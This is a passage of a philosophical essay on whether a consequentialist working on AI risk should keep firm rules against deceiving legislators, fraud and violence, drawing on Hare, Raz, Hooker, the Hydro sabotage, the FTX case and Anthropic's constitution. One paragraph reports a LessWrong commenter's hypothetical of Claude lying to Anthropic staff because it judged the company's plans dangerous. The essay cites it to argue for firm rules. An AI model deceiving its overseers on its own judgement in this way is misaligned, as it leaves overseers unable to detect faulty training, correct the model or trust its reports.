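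The main objection is that the ten harmful lies are irrelevant to tonight's choice, because being accurate now won't prevent any of them. She might answer that adopting a rule and keeping it are one continuous action. Adams considers a similar defence of Jack, which supposes that Jack deliberately trained himself to be less careful about using his time well. His lingering would then be an unavoidable part of a sensible act, like hitting the ground after jumping from a burning building. Adams rejects the comparison because Jack can still walk away from the choir screen, whereas someone who has jumped can't decide not to land.

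Edward McClennen gave a better reply in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), where he defended what he called resolute choice. People who expect to abandon a good plan must either give it up in advance or go to the trouble of binding themselves to it, as Ulysses did by having his sailors tie him to the mast. The researcher, for example, might need two colleagues to check every briefing. A resolute person gets the benefits of the plan without that trouble, and McClennen thought it strange to call her less rational than people who do worse by their own standards.

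But the man who took the drug also did better by being irrational, so doing better doesn't prove that each act was rational. The objection is especially awkward for a consequentialist, because if she is certain that the lie is best but sticks to her plan anyway, Smart could accuse her of worshipping plans instead of rules.

### Not reopening the question

Richard Holton defends a more modest view in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). He defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to withstand desires the person expects to have later. He thinks it can be rational to keep a resolution by not reconsidering it, because temptation changes people's judgement as well as their desires. A smoker who reconsiders quitting when he badly wants a cigarette may sincerely conclude that one more would do no harm. On this view, premise 4 needs qualifying, since a rational person can act on an earlier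 decision without asking again what would be right.

The toxin puzzle shows the limits of this argument. If you reconsider once the money is in your account, temptation hasn't distorted your judgement, because drinking the toxin really would be pointless. Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, distinguished the cases by asking what the person would later regret. A smoker who gives in will probably wish he hadn't, but someone who doesn't drink the toxin and keeps the money has nothing to regret.

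The researcher can't tell which of these people she resembles. If she lied whenever she concluded that she should mislead people, she would have reason to regret it five times out of six. It is therefore sensible for her not to reopen the question, but mostly because her judgement is unreliable, so Holton's view gives her little support if she is certain. His view does mean she doesn't have to refute a new argument before every vote.

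She can still do this after she has done the calculation, because noticing that something would be good is different from reconsidering whether to do it. The smoker can think about how much he would enjoy a cigarette without reconsidering his decision. The researcher can likewise notice that her calculation favoured exaggerating, send the accurate briefing, and discuss the rule with her colleagues after the vote. How firm her rule is then depends on when she allows herself to reconsider it.

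### Leaving some reasons out

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the philosopher of law Joseph Raz offered another way of rejecting premise 4. In his example, a friend tells Ann at the end of a long day about an investment that she has to accept by midnight. Ann can follow the arguments for it but is too tired to trust her own assessment, so she declines without concluding that the investment is bad. She has what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

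Raz thought that rules work in this way. If the researcher's rule excludes the good that a lie would do by helping to pass a law, she can believe that this good outweighs everything on the other side and still rationally not act on it, because an excluded reason isn't weighed against the others, however strong it is. An exclusionary rule is therefore stronger than the rules with weight that Schauer's classification seemed to leave available to a consequentialist.

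Such a rule still has limits, but they depend mainly on the kind of reason for breaking it. The researcher's rule could exclude the benefits of winning votes but not the need to save someone from a gunman. She could then lie to the gunman but would never exaggerate to a legislature, however much she thought depended on the law.

Critics doubt that a rational person can ignore a reason she knows is good. Ann's case may show only that tired people should give their own judgements less weight. If so, Raz has restated the argument for doubting the calculation. If the researcher is certain of her calculation, she seems to have no ground for excluding it. If her ground is that legislators need to rely on her, the toxin problem returns when a lie would be undetectable, because they would rely on her anyway.

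In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones when discussing whether people should obey a mistaken authority. Someone adding thirty numbers, only one of them with a decimal fraction, can see at once that a whole number is the wrong answer, though the error may be tiny. An answer that is out by thousands may look plausible until someone repeats the whole sum. People can depart from a rule when it is clearly mistaken without losing its benefits. But if they have to redo all the reasoning to find out whether the rule is greatly mistaken, they are relying on the judgement it was meant to replace.

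This is the best defence of an exclusionary rule on consequentialist grounds. The researcher can treat a case as an exception if anyone could see that it is one, as with the gunman, but not because she has worked out that the law would prevent a catastrophe. The defence justifies a policy of excluding such calculations better than it justifies each act under the policy, because she does less good whenever she ignores a calculation that is correct.

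### Where the answers lead to different conduct

The table applies these arguments to three versions of the researcher's case. In all three, the lie would be undetectable and would not affect her later conduct. In the last two columns, she has become certain, after a long calculation, that lying would have the best results.

| Defence of the rule | Premise it rejects | One verdict in six is right, gain of 50 | Certain, gain of 50 | Certain, gain of 5,000 |
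|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubting the calculation | 2 | Keep | Break | Break |
| A disposition worth having (Parfit) | 4, as a claim about people | Keep | Keep, though this is wrong | Break, if the disposition gives way |
| The best code of rules (Hooker) | 1 | Keep | Keep, and this is right | Break only to prevent a disaster |
| Plans, by Gauthier's later test | 4 | Keep | Keep | Break |
| Excluded reasons (Raz) | 4 | Keep | Keep | Keep |

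Adams would agree with Hooker about the middle case if the most useful conscience forbids the lie. Holton's view gives the same results as Raz's while the agent leaves the question closed. If she has good reason to reopen it, Holton's view gives the same results as the view that she should doubt the calculation.

In the ordinary case, where the researcher is as fallible as usual and the gain from breaking the rule is moderate, everyone would keep the rule except someone who simply trusts the calculation. The researcher's doubt about her calculation is enough to defend keeping it, so she doesn't need a new theory of morality or rationality.

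When the researcher is certain and the gain is 50, Parfit and Hooker disagree only about how to describe what she does. Both expect a good person to be accurate, and Parfit adds that someone in Clare's position should feel no remorse and need not try to act differently next time. Someone whose only reason for keeping the rule is doubt about the calculation would lie. This difference in conduct arises only if the researcher can be certain, and with so little evidence about AI catastrophes, she seldom can be.

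The size of the gain raises a more practical problem. Suppose a colleague tells her on the night before the vote that the law is worth 5,000 units of good, not 50. She can ignore the new figure if her rule excludes such figures, but she has to take it seriously if she relies on doubting her calculation or on Gauthier's test, because a large enough gain would then justify the lie. Being able to ignore it is a considerable advantage on a subject where anyone can multiply an estimate by a hundred without fear of being contradicted. But if her colleague is right, she will forgo 5,000 units of good by ignoring the figure.

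## When critical thinking may override a rule

The researcher needs to know when she may take a figure like her colleague's 5,000 seriously. Hare gave three occasions for setting intuition aside and thinking critically: when principles conflict, when a case is so unusual that principles learned from ordinary cases may not suit it, and when people are choosing the principles themselves.

When rules conflict or a case is unusual, critical thinking may override a rule, breaking it once but keeping it for other cases. When critical thinking is used to choose principles, it may revise a rule, replacing it for all future cases. Suppose a developer let the researcher test another model in return for a promise of secrecy, and a legislator now asks whether she has seen any other system switch off its monitoring. She has, so saying no would mislead him, but saying yes would break her promise. Hare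 thought philosophers who believe in simple principles without exceptions leave a person in such a conflict like "a rat in an insoluble maze".

These occasions restrict critical thinking less than they seem to. Every new situation differs somehow from the ones a person learned from, so she can always ask whether the difference matters. Hare accepted that this question "can arise in any case", and called it intellectual sloth to pretend otherwise. But he also warned that people under stress distort their reasoning to suit themselves, and that someone who overrates his own powers may end up as a fallen archangel.

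Hare noticed another danger. A person who can keep believing in a principle while breaking it for a good moral reason can also keep believing in it while breaking it for no moral reason, on what Hare calls a "moral holiday". He thought that breaking a promise for the sake of the Australian friend was psychologically quite close to breaking it for one's own pleasure. So the researcher's continuing belief in honesty is no evidence that this particular lie is a justified exception.

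### McDonough's objection

McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that people would need critical thinking nearly all the time, not just now and then as Hare expected. If intuitive principles are simple and rigid, they will often conflict or fail to cover a case, and each time the person has to calculate like an act utilitarian. If they are loose, like "be kind to your friends", applying them takes judgement, and Hare's account of the intuitive level doesn't explain where that judgement comes from.

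McDonough borrows part of this argument from the philosopher J. O. Urmson, who thought it absurd to call the father's problem in Oxford a conflict of rules. Hardly anyone has a rule about showing friends round. The father has to weigh many considerations, including the general welfare, and none is decisive. Hare replied that people can learn to apply loose principles well, as experienced jurors learn to tell which witnesses are truthful, because they may find out later whether they were right. McDonough wasn't convinced, and mentions a judge in a sexual assault trial who dismissed a child's testimony because the child, asked how often it had happened, answered "Millions of times". Ignoring exaggerated testimony is a good rule, but the judge needed to recognize when to set it aside.

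Hare came close to conceding the point. Discussing the principle of suffering fools gladly, he said people should end up applying critical thinking to "pretty well all our acts to some degree". McDonough concludes that people would then have to think like the archangel and the prole at once. He prefers Aristotle's view that mature people rely on practical wisdom and eventually outgrow rules.

The objection is stronger against principles like kindness and loyalty than against prohibitions. A person can usually obey several prohibitions at once by declining to act. The researcher can tell the legislator that she isn't free to discuss other systems without misleading him or breaking her promise. Her rule against misleading people conflicts much more often with her wish to reduce the risk from AI. If she counts that wish as another principle, every useful lie becomes a conflict of principles,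 and McDonough is right about her. She should therefore count only conflicts with specific duties, such as a promise or the safety of someone in her care.

Some of these conflicts don't need critical thinking either. Eggleston, in a paper on Hooker's theory, points out that a rule-based theory can include a priority rule that determines which rules take precedence, as John Rawls's theory of justice does. The researcher could decide in advance to protect confidentiality by staying silent but never by giving a false answer.

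### Stricter and looser licences

In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, Moore advises never breaking a rule that is generally useful and generally practised, which leaves no room for an override, whatever the stakes. Hooker is less strict and allows an exception to prevent disasters. Woollard discusses whether this exception is vague, and notes that Hooker thinks it is but doesn't see that as a problem. Between breaking a promise to avoid a small inconvenience and breaking one to save a city, there may be cases where nothing settles what a person ought to do. That may be acceptable in a theory of right and wrong, but it is a bigger problem for someone who badly wants a law to pass and has to decide for herself whether losing the vote would be a disaster.

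Schauer allows for rules that only especially strong reasons, of any kind, can override. To apply such a rule, the researcher has to examine a reason long enough to see how strong it is. That is easy when a gunman asks where his victim went. But, as with Raz's great mistakes, she can't judge the law's effect on the risk of extinction without a full calculation.

Yudkowsky does not make his rules absolute because, as he writes in *Ethical Injunctions*, "The universe isn't kind enough for me to trust that." He sets no threshold for breaking a rule, but he scorns people who break their rules at the first opportunity without looking "twice and then a third time" for alternatives. He also treats some rules as firmer than others. He thinks the saboteurs of the *Hydro* may have faced an exception to the rule against killing innocent people, but he knows of nobody who has knowingly faced an exception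 to the rule against deceiving oneself.

### The sinking of the *Hydro*

The ferry *Hydro* carried heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. German scientists wanted it for a nuclear reactor, and a working reactor could have produced plutonium for a bomb. By early 1944 the Germans had stopped making heavy water at Vemork, in southern Norway, and were sending their stocks to Germany by train and by ferry across Lake Tinn. The local resistance planned to sink the *Hydro*, knowing that friends and neighbours might be on board.

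According to PBS's *Hitler's Sunken Secret* (2005), the saboteurs told London that they doubted the operation was worth the likely reprisals, and asked for a decision that evening if possible. London answered at once that destroying the heavy water was very important. PBS's note on the telegrams explains that the Allied command judged the probable loss of Norwegian lives regrettable but necessary. The saboteurs and their contacts tried to limit that loss. A contact at the plant delayed the shipment so that it would cross on a Sunday, and the saboteurs timed the bomb to sink the ferry in deep water but close enough to shore for rescue. Fourteen Norwegians and four German soldiers died.

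The sinking probably achieved very little. In *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995), the historian Ole Kristian Grimnes explains that the Germans had given up on a bomb by the autumn of 1942, before any Allied operation against Vemork. The ferry carried the equivalent of about half a ton of pure heavy water, mostly in very dilute form, and PBS reports that a single reactor would have needed about five tons.

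The British knew only some of this. Grimnes writes that from the spring of 1943 they were coming to believe that the Germans did not expect to have a bomb in time for the war. But as late as November 1944, an intelligence analysis still described the purpose of the German work as very hard to judge. The Allies' original alarm had come mostly from knowing how far their own research had advanced, rather than from specific knowledge of the German programme.

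Moore's "never" would have forbidden sinking the ferry, unless the war had so weakened the practice of sparing civilians that his argument no longer applied. A German atomic bomb would have been a disaster by any standard, so Hooker's exception depends on whether the sinking was necessary to prevent one. It wasn't, but officials in London couldn't be sure of that. Schauer's exception for especially strong reasons raises the same difficulty, because the reason for the sinking was strong only if the heavy water mattered to the German bomb effort.

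A calculation of expected deaths is much more permissive. Suppose a German bomb would have killed 100,000 people. Leaving reprisals aside, sinking the ferry would have saved more lives than it cost, on average, if the chance that it prevented a bomb was above

18 ÷ 100,000 = 0.018%

or about one in 5,600. London could reasonably have thought the chance was higher than that, so the decision may have been justified even though it turned out to achieve so little. But the same sum would have justified sinking the ferry on very weak evidence.

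The researcher's case is weaker than the saboteurs'. Heavy water at the bottom of a lake can't reach a reactor, but her exaggeration helps only if it changes votes and the law then works. The resistance had also considered blowing up the train instead. In an earlier raid, in February 1943, commandos had destroyed the plant's equipment without killing anyone. They had rejected a plan to kill the sentries because the Germans might have shot Norwegian workers in reprisal. The saboteurs also asked people who knew more than they did. Their example shows the limits of asking too, since the people they asked in London shared their fear of a German bomb and replied within hours.

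### A threshold for breaking the rule

Suppose the researcher concludes that she should break her rule. Let q be the chance that her verdict is right, G the gain if it is, L the loss if it isn't, and K the cost to trust and later conduct, which she pays either way. The expected value of the breach is

qG − (1 − q)L − K

so she should break the rule only if

qG > (1 − q)L + K

Her record of mistaken verdicts gave q = 1/6 and L = 20, and the effect of one lie on her own later conduct gave K = 20. The right-hand side is then 16.7 + 20 = 36.7, so G must exceed 6 × 36.7 = 220.

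Without K, the threshold was 100. Even a K of 20 adds 120 to it, because she incurs K in all six breaches but can expect the gain in only one. The threshold therefore rises steeply when her judgement is poor or when other people learn of the lie. The right-hand column uses the earlier estimate of K for a lie that ten colleagues hear about.

| Chance that her verdict is right | G must exceed, if K = 20 | G must exceed, if K = 120 |
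|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 60 | 260 |
| 1 in 3 | 100 | 400 |
| 1 in 6 | 220 | 820 |
| 1 in 50 | 1,980 | 6,980 |

This calculation produces a threshold, but she has a threshold rule only if she settles the threshold beforehand and doesn't calculate at all in cases that clearly fall short of it. If she estimates all four quantities before every vote, she has only a rule with weight, though a heavy one.

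### Who applies the formula

Someone tempted to break the rule is in a poor position to estimate these values. Suppose the true values are those above and the real gain is 50. The left-hand side is 8.3 and the right-hand side is 36.7, so the lie fails the test. If the researcher doubles q and G and halves L and K on the night before the vote, the left-hand side becomes 33.3 and the right-hand side 16.7, so the lie passes. Each of her estimates is off by only a factor of two, which would be unusually accurate for estimates about AI policy.

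She can reduce this problem by fixing the threshold in advance. If she sets q, L and K from whatever record she has while she is not under pressure, she leaves less to adjust later. But she would still have to estimate G under pressure, so it is better to describe the exceptions by facts that other people could check, such as "Someone will be killed tonight unless I deceive the person threatening them", than by an estimate such as "The gain exceeds 220".

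Delay gives her a chance to recover the calm in which she chose the rule. As McDonough notes, Hare usually reserved critical thinking for a "cool hour". But a legislature won't postpone its vote for her, so she needs a default for when she can't wait. Keeping the rule is safer because she can add to an accurate briefing later but can't easily withdraw a false one. For real emergencies, such as the case of the guards at the Berlin Wall, she can use an exception written in advance.

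Outside judgement could help most. In the example of the 100 occasions, the researcher approved two good lies and ten harmful ones. Suppose she must also get a reviewer's approval, and the reviewer approves both of the good ones. The threshold then depends on how many of her mistakes the reviewer shares:

| Harmful lies the reviewer also approves | Chance that a jointly approved lie is right | G must exceed, if K = 20 |
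|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 6 | 220 |
| 5 | 2 in 7 | 120 |
| 1 | 2 in 3 | 40 |

A reviewer who was as accurate as she is but made unrelated mistakes would approve about one of the ten. The threshold would fall to 40, so a lie that gained 50 would pass. But a colleague who wants the law as much as she does will probably share most of her mistakes, as London shared the saboteurs' fear. She would learn more from someone who thinks the law unimportant. However, anyone she consults will learn that she is willing to lie. If that raised K to 120, the threshold would be 190 even with the most independent reviewer in the table.

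Openness is hard to combine with deception, but not impossible. The researcher can publish her exceptions in advance if they would still work once everyone knew about them, as an exception for gunmen would. She can also commit to disclosing any breach afterwards, which would give others a chance to repair the damage and give her some evidence of how reliable her verdicts are. If she couldn't bear to tell the legislators even years later, she has probably underestimated K.

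### When every case looks exceptional

Work on AI risk can nearly always fit both Hare's description of an unusual case and Hooker's description of a disaster. For example, when a researcher briefs a legislature about a new model, nobody has briefed it about that model before, and the same will be true of the next model. A researcher who lets both kinds of case override her rule against misleading people, without further conditions, may find that the rule covers hardly any of her work.

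A reader's comment on *Claude's new constitution*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes how this would affect an organisation. The commenter imagines staff at the AI company Anthropic catching Claude, its AI model, doing something underhand. Claude could explain that it had lied because the company's plans were increasing the risk of catastrophe and there was no time to persuade anyone. Some staff would accept this explanation and others wouldn't, so the company might not conclude that its training had gone wrong. The commenter thinks that training Claude simply to obey would make a breach easier for everyone to recognise. The researcher's employer would have the same difficulty. Her colleagues could establish that she had broken a firm rule without first agreeing about the risk of extinction, which they would have to do if she were allowed to lie whenever the stakes were high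 enough.

Hare lets critical thinking override a rule in unusual cases. This permission is narrower if a case counts as unusual only when the reasons for the rule don't apply. Someone working in AI might have a rule against misleading people because they rely on her and because she is a poor judge of when to mislead them. Those reasons don't apply when the person asking is a border guard looking for a refugee. They still apply when a model architecture is new, and the lack of precedents makes her judgement less reliable. Novelty in AI is therefore usually a reason to keep the rule.

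She can also check her estimates of the stakes by adding them up. Suppose she thinks the total risk of catastrophe is 10%, and that lying would lower it by one percentage point on each of 40 occasions in her career. Together those lies would lower the risk by 40 points, which is impossible. Even if they eliminated the whole risk, they would lower it by an average of only a quarter of a point each, and thousands of other people are also working on the problem. This check corrects some exaggeration, but it doesn't settle whether she should lie, because lowering the risk of human extinction by even a quarter of a point would prevent an enormous amount of expected harm.

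As before, enormous stakes favour a breach only if they increase the gain more than the losses, L and K. A gain of 5,000 easily exceeds the earlier threshold of 220, but with q at 1/6, she should still refuse it if L and K are each more than about 455.

A disaster exception for someone in her position therefore needs conditions that her ordinary work doesn't meet. The harm should be close and identifiable, the breach should be very likely to prevent it, and honest alternatives should clearly have failed. The close vote doesn't meet these conditions, because she can't identify the disaster that would follow or show that the exaggeration would prevent it. The conditions would also rule out a justified lie if a catastrophe really did depend on a slow chain of political events. Someone who thinks such cases are common will find the conditions too strict, but will also have difficulty explaining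 how to recognise those cases.

### Override or revision

Before overriding a rule, the researcher should write down her reason without naming the law, the model or herself, and estimate how many of her next 100 briefings it would apply to. If her reason is that a close vote affects the risk from AI, it may apply to 40 of them. She is then proposing to change the rule, even if she thinks of it as a single exception. She should judge the new rule by what would happen if a fallible person like her followed it in all 40.

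A revision also takes effect later, whereas she would have to act on an override tonight, while she still wants the result. If the new rule applies only to briefings after the current vote, she can't use it to win that vote, so she has less reason to deceive herself about its merits. She has time to ask other people, including those who rely on her.

Revising the rules also answers part of McDonough's objection. If the same two principles conflict every month, the researcher doesn't need to settle the conflict from scratch each time. After the legislator's question about other models, she could ask developers for terms that let her disclose serious safety failures, and tell legislators from the start that she can't discuss some of her work. She would then do her critical thinking mostly when she writes or changes her rules, as Hare hoped.

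Some revisions should make a rule stricter. In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky says he has had to make his ethics much stricter than what he was taught, partly because the modern world is more complicated. If experience leads the researcher to add exceptions but never prohibitions, she should suspect that she is revising her rules to suit herself.

### Anthropic's hard constraints

Anthropic faced a related choice when it wrote the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Claude uses the document during training to criticise and revise its own answers. It includes "hard constraints", among them a ban on giving meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks (Fortune, 2026), but these are the exception. *Claude's Constitution* explains that Anthropic mostly wants Claude to understand the relevant considerations well enough that it could work out suitable rules itself.

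Anthropic's reasons for having any hard constraints resemble the consequentialist's reasons for firm rules. In its announcement, Anthropic says that bright lines can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable. People can rely on a predictable model, and testing helps them notice when something has gone wrong. Anthropic also says, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, that it keeps Claude's ethics within these limits mainly because its efforts to give Claude good values may fail, which means that it doesn't know the value of q in the threshold formula.

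The company concedes that people or models can apply such rules badly in situations nobody foresaw, or follow them too rigidly. It therefore uses them only for some especially high-stakes behaviour. This may look like the opposite of Hooker's approach, which relaxes rules when the stakes are highest. But the stakes lie on different sides. A disaster exception is for cases where keeping the rule would be disastrous, whereas helping with a bioweapon would be disastrous if the person asking turned out to be a terrorist. Suppose Claude could judge correctly 99% of the time that such help was harmless, and each mistake cost a million units. Even with K at zero, the gain from helping would have to exceed

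0.01 × 1,000,000 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 10,100

A legitimate scientist would rarely gain that much and could often get help elsewhere. The case for a ban without exceptions is less clear for the researcher, because disaster may follow whether she keeps the ban or breaks it.

Another difference is that the researcher might break her rule only once, whereas Claude answers a very large number of people. An argument that persuades it to make an exception in one conversation is likely to work in others, especially if users share it. An override by a widely used model can therefore have the effects of a rule change that nobody approved.

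*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic as saying that parts of its current thinking may later look "deeply wrong in retrospect", and that it intends to revise the constitution as its understanding improves. The people who write a rule can thus treat it as provisional even if the model must follow it without exception. This works only if the writers are careful about how they make changes, since a company can be tempted too. The post suggests that Anthropic promise to at least consult Amanda Askell, who works on the constitution, and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and to say publicly if it overrules either of them.

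## Which rules this supports for people working on AI risk

Besides a rule against misleading people, the researcher and her colleagues might adopt rules against fraud and violence. Some people in the field also think that nobody should work for the companies building the most powerful models. The arguments from error, trust and self-control support some of these rules much better than others.

### Fraud and the collapse of FTX

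Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the best-known supporter of effective altruism, and his foundation funded work on AI risk. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction, finding that he had told customers their money was safe while spending it on property, political contributions and investments, and had falsified records to hide this. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week (ABC News, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*).

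The courts have established what Sam Bankman-Fried did, but it is less clear how far expected-value reasoning led him to do it. The main evidence that it did is the testimony of Caroline Ellison, his former girlfriend, who ran his trading firm, Alameda Research. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie’*, she testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that utilitarian justifications of rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" didn't work. By her account, then, he rejected the kind of argument that Hare and Railton make. Ellison said his view made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal over time."

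She also testified that he would happily flip a coin if tails destroyed the world and heads made it twice as good. The judge, Lewis Kaplan, cited this at the sentencing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024). If the world as it is has a value of 1, the flip has an expected value of

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

which is no better than leaving the coin alone. If heads made the world 2.1 times as good, one flip would have an expected value of 1.05, and ten in a row would have an expected value of about 1.63. But the world would survive ten flips only once in 1,024 tries. Someone who accepts every bet of this kind will almost certainly lose everything, even if he never makes a mistake in his arithmetic.

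Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, argued for leniency by telling the court that his client "makes decisions with math in his head" and not with malice. The prosecutor replied that this was a reason to keep Bankman-Fried locked up, because he would do it again if he thought the maths justified it, as Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports. The exchange illustrates why people distrust someone who keeps rules only when his calculations favour doing so.

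Other evidence points to more ordinary motives. Ellison had pleaded guilty to related crimes and was testifying for the prosecution, so she had something to gain by blaming Bankman-Fried's influence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Alameda lost heavily when cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022, and that he used customers' money to cover the losses. A trader with no interest in moral philosophy might have done the same. Prosecutors also said he bought luxury property and lived lavishly. A week after the collapse, a contributor to Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) doubted that anyone had committed fraud to maximise utility, although that was long before Ellison testified.

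The philosopher William MacAskill, who had introduced Bankman-Fried to effective altruism, emphasised weak oversight. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) points out that FTX had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer. Three colleagues took part in the fraud, including Nishad Singh, whom people had described to MacAskill as kind, thoughtful and honest. Ryan Carey replied that ideology mattered too, because Bankman-Fried had argued a decade earlier that stealing was not wrong in principle.

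Expected-value reasoning seems more likely to have weakened an objection that might have stopped people who already had a motive than to have caused the fraud by itself. That would fit Ellison's description of how she changed, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

The grounds for a firm rule against fraud don't depend on what Bankman-Fried was thinking. Anyone who controls other people's money has an obvious reason to persuade himself that he should use it. Christiano's test is to consider what would happen if everyone knew, and the fraud fails it completely. Customers deposit money only because they expect the exchange to leave it alone, so they wouldn't deposit any if they knew that its owner would spend it for a good enough cause. The harm also extends to the cause. MacAskill says that more than a million people lost money, dozens of projects lost funding they had received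 or been promised, and the scandal made things harder for thousands of people who were honestly trying to do good.

Someone working on AI risk can therefore reasonably treat "never defraud anyone" as a rule she never breaks in practice. Few people in her position will face a case that justifies an exception, and someone who thinks she has found one is much more likely to be wrong than right.

Bankman-Fried's side argued that investors had largely recovered their money. According to Molly White, Kaplan answered that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins isn't entitled to a lighter sentence for paying it back. A consequentialist who judges actions by their expected results can agree, because a later rise in cryptocurrency prices doesn't make the original gamble with customers' money any better.

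MacAskill thinks effective altruists should now be stricter than other people about ordinary rules. If everyone drives at 35 miles an hour in a 30 zone, effective altruists should drive at 30, because onlookers have become more suspicious of them. Another forum user replied that the real problem was one man driving at 60 while colleagues who noticed failed to stop him. An employee who would never take customers' money also needs to decide what she will do if she learns that her employer has taken it.

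### Honesty about the risk

Yudkowsky objected to lying about an intelligence explosion partly because lies are risky. In *Ethical Injunctions* he adds that honest methods are often simpler than dishonest ones, and that a person who gives up his ethical inhibitions has to survive on "raw calculation." He wrote this in 2008, when few people outside his field were listening. The argument from trust is stronger now that legislators and the public are listening too.

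In September 2026, three Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) took the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise". They also reported critics' view that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. People who can't check a warning have to judge it by what they know of whoever gives it.

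Moore's argument gives her less support here, because exaggeration is common in politics. But accuracy is the normal practice in reporting scientific results, and the argument from trust doesn't depend on everyone else being honest. If other groups exaggerate and legislators can tell from her record that she doesn't, they have more reason to listen to her. She can therefore hold this rule as firmly as the rule against fraud, provided it covers only people who rely on her for an account of the risk and so doesn't forbid lying to a gunman.

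The rule should also forbid her to make the danger sound smaller than she thinks it is. Jacob Coxon, one of the three researchers, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If she tells colleagues that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe but tells a legislature that the risk is "worth monitoring", she has misled the legislature, even if she thinks of it as caution or good manners.

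People can also end up with false beliefs even when nobody has said anything false. Anna Salamon's *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025), an essay on how ethical rules help people work together, describes three habits that can together have this effect. People who take money from the AI industry try not to say things that would annoy it, such as that a pause would have advantages. Others politely avoid questioning their motives. When many senior people seem to dismiss an idea, everyone assumes that something is wrong with it. An idea can then look discredited because the people who might have defended it had reasons to keep quiet.

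A ban on misleading statements doesn't solve this problem. The researcher could add a rule that she will volunteer her opinion on important questions, but it couldn't be nearly as firm. She would have to weigh it against her need to keep secrets and to work with other people.

### Violence

Someone who believes that AI could kill all eight billion people alive can easily produce a calculation in favour of violence. If an attack lowered the risk by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average. The same method could justify almost any attack, however unlikely it was to work.

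The calculation assumes that the attacker knows whether the attack would raise or lower the risk. As Salamon notes, the effects of political assassinations are often hard to predict. Killing the head of an AI company would leave its models, staff and competitors in place, and it could lead governments to treat everyone who campaigns about AI risk as a threat. If violence can raise the risk as well as lower it, a larger catastrophe increases both the expected harm and the expected benefit of an attack, just as it does for the researcher's lie.

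Scott Alexander's post *What Deontological Bars?* adds that without a firm rule against assassination, every leader would face constant attempts, because some gun owner always believes that leader's policies are deadly. The country would then fall apart or turn into a security state.

The rule against private violence is useful, and nearly everyone keeps it. Alexander points out that occasional breaches don't change this, and that the recent attempts on President Trump's life don't entitle his supporters to retaliate. Considerations of error, trust, example and general practice all support the rule, so it can be as firm as the rule against fraud. It doesn't prohibit immediate self-defence or lawful policing.

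In 2026, after attacks on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the campaign group PauseAI publicly condemned violence. Yudkowsky also opposes violence by individuals, but he supports an international treaty that states would enforce, if necessary by destroying illegal data centres from the air. Critics say that this is advocating violence too. His defenders reply that under a treaty everyone knows in advance what will lead to the use of force and can avoid it. The argument from error also applies more strongly to a lone attacker, who relies entirely on his own calculation, than to a treaty, under which many people have to agree on when to use force. A rule about personal conduct doesn't settle whether states should take the risk of enforcing such a treaty.

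### Alexander's two possible bars

Almost nobody in the field disputes these rules. Alexander's post is mainly about two other rules that divide "constraint consequentialists", his term for people who try to improve the world without breaking certain hard-and-fast rules. Some want to work with the least irresponsible AI companies and help them reach superintelligence before their competitors. Others want to pause or ban AI research. Each group suspects the other of breaking a hard-and-fast moral rule.

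Supporters of a pause suspect that a moral rule forbids helping AI companies. If one company has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe and another has an 80% chance, helping the second seems a little like endorsing evil. Alexander mentions a Twitter poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as the average guard. Taking the job would have better results than leaving it to someone else, but a moral rule might still forbid it.

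People who work with AI companies suspect there is a rule against some kinds of mass campaigning. To win national elections, a movement might have to work with both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, ally with people who just don't want a data centre near their homes, train TikTok influencers, and chant empty slogans outside company offices. Its leaders would have limited control over who turned up. Alexander says peaceful groups spend an "inordinate" amount of effort keeping violent people out, though campaigners dispute this.

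To decide between these suspicions, Alexander looks for a general test of which actions are forbidden. He begins with the familiar advice to act as if your maxim would become a general law. This forbids assassination, but it also seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army, which would end war if every country did it but would be a disaster if Ukraine did it alone.

His second attempt is "Don't be the first person to defect from a generally functioning norm". This rule allows Ukraine to keep its army, because other countries already have armies. But people who want to break a norm will always look for signs that it has stopped functioning. The rule would also allow Alexander to exaggerate the benefits of a very effective charity on his blog to attract donations, which he thinks is wrong. He wouldn't be the first to defect, since nobody could seriously claim that the internet has a functioning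 norm against mild misinformation.

He therefore tries a third version, that you shouldn't do something that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so that you would be cooperating while your enemy defects. Ukraine would be defenseless against its enemies without an army, but Alexander's blog can survive without misinformation. The table applies the three tests to his examples, assuming that AI companies are as dangerous as supporters of a pause believe.

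| Act | General law | Not the first to defect | Not cooperating while an enemy defects |
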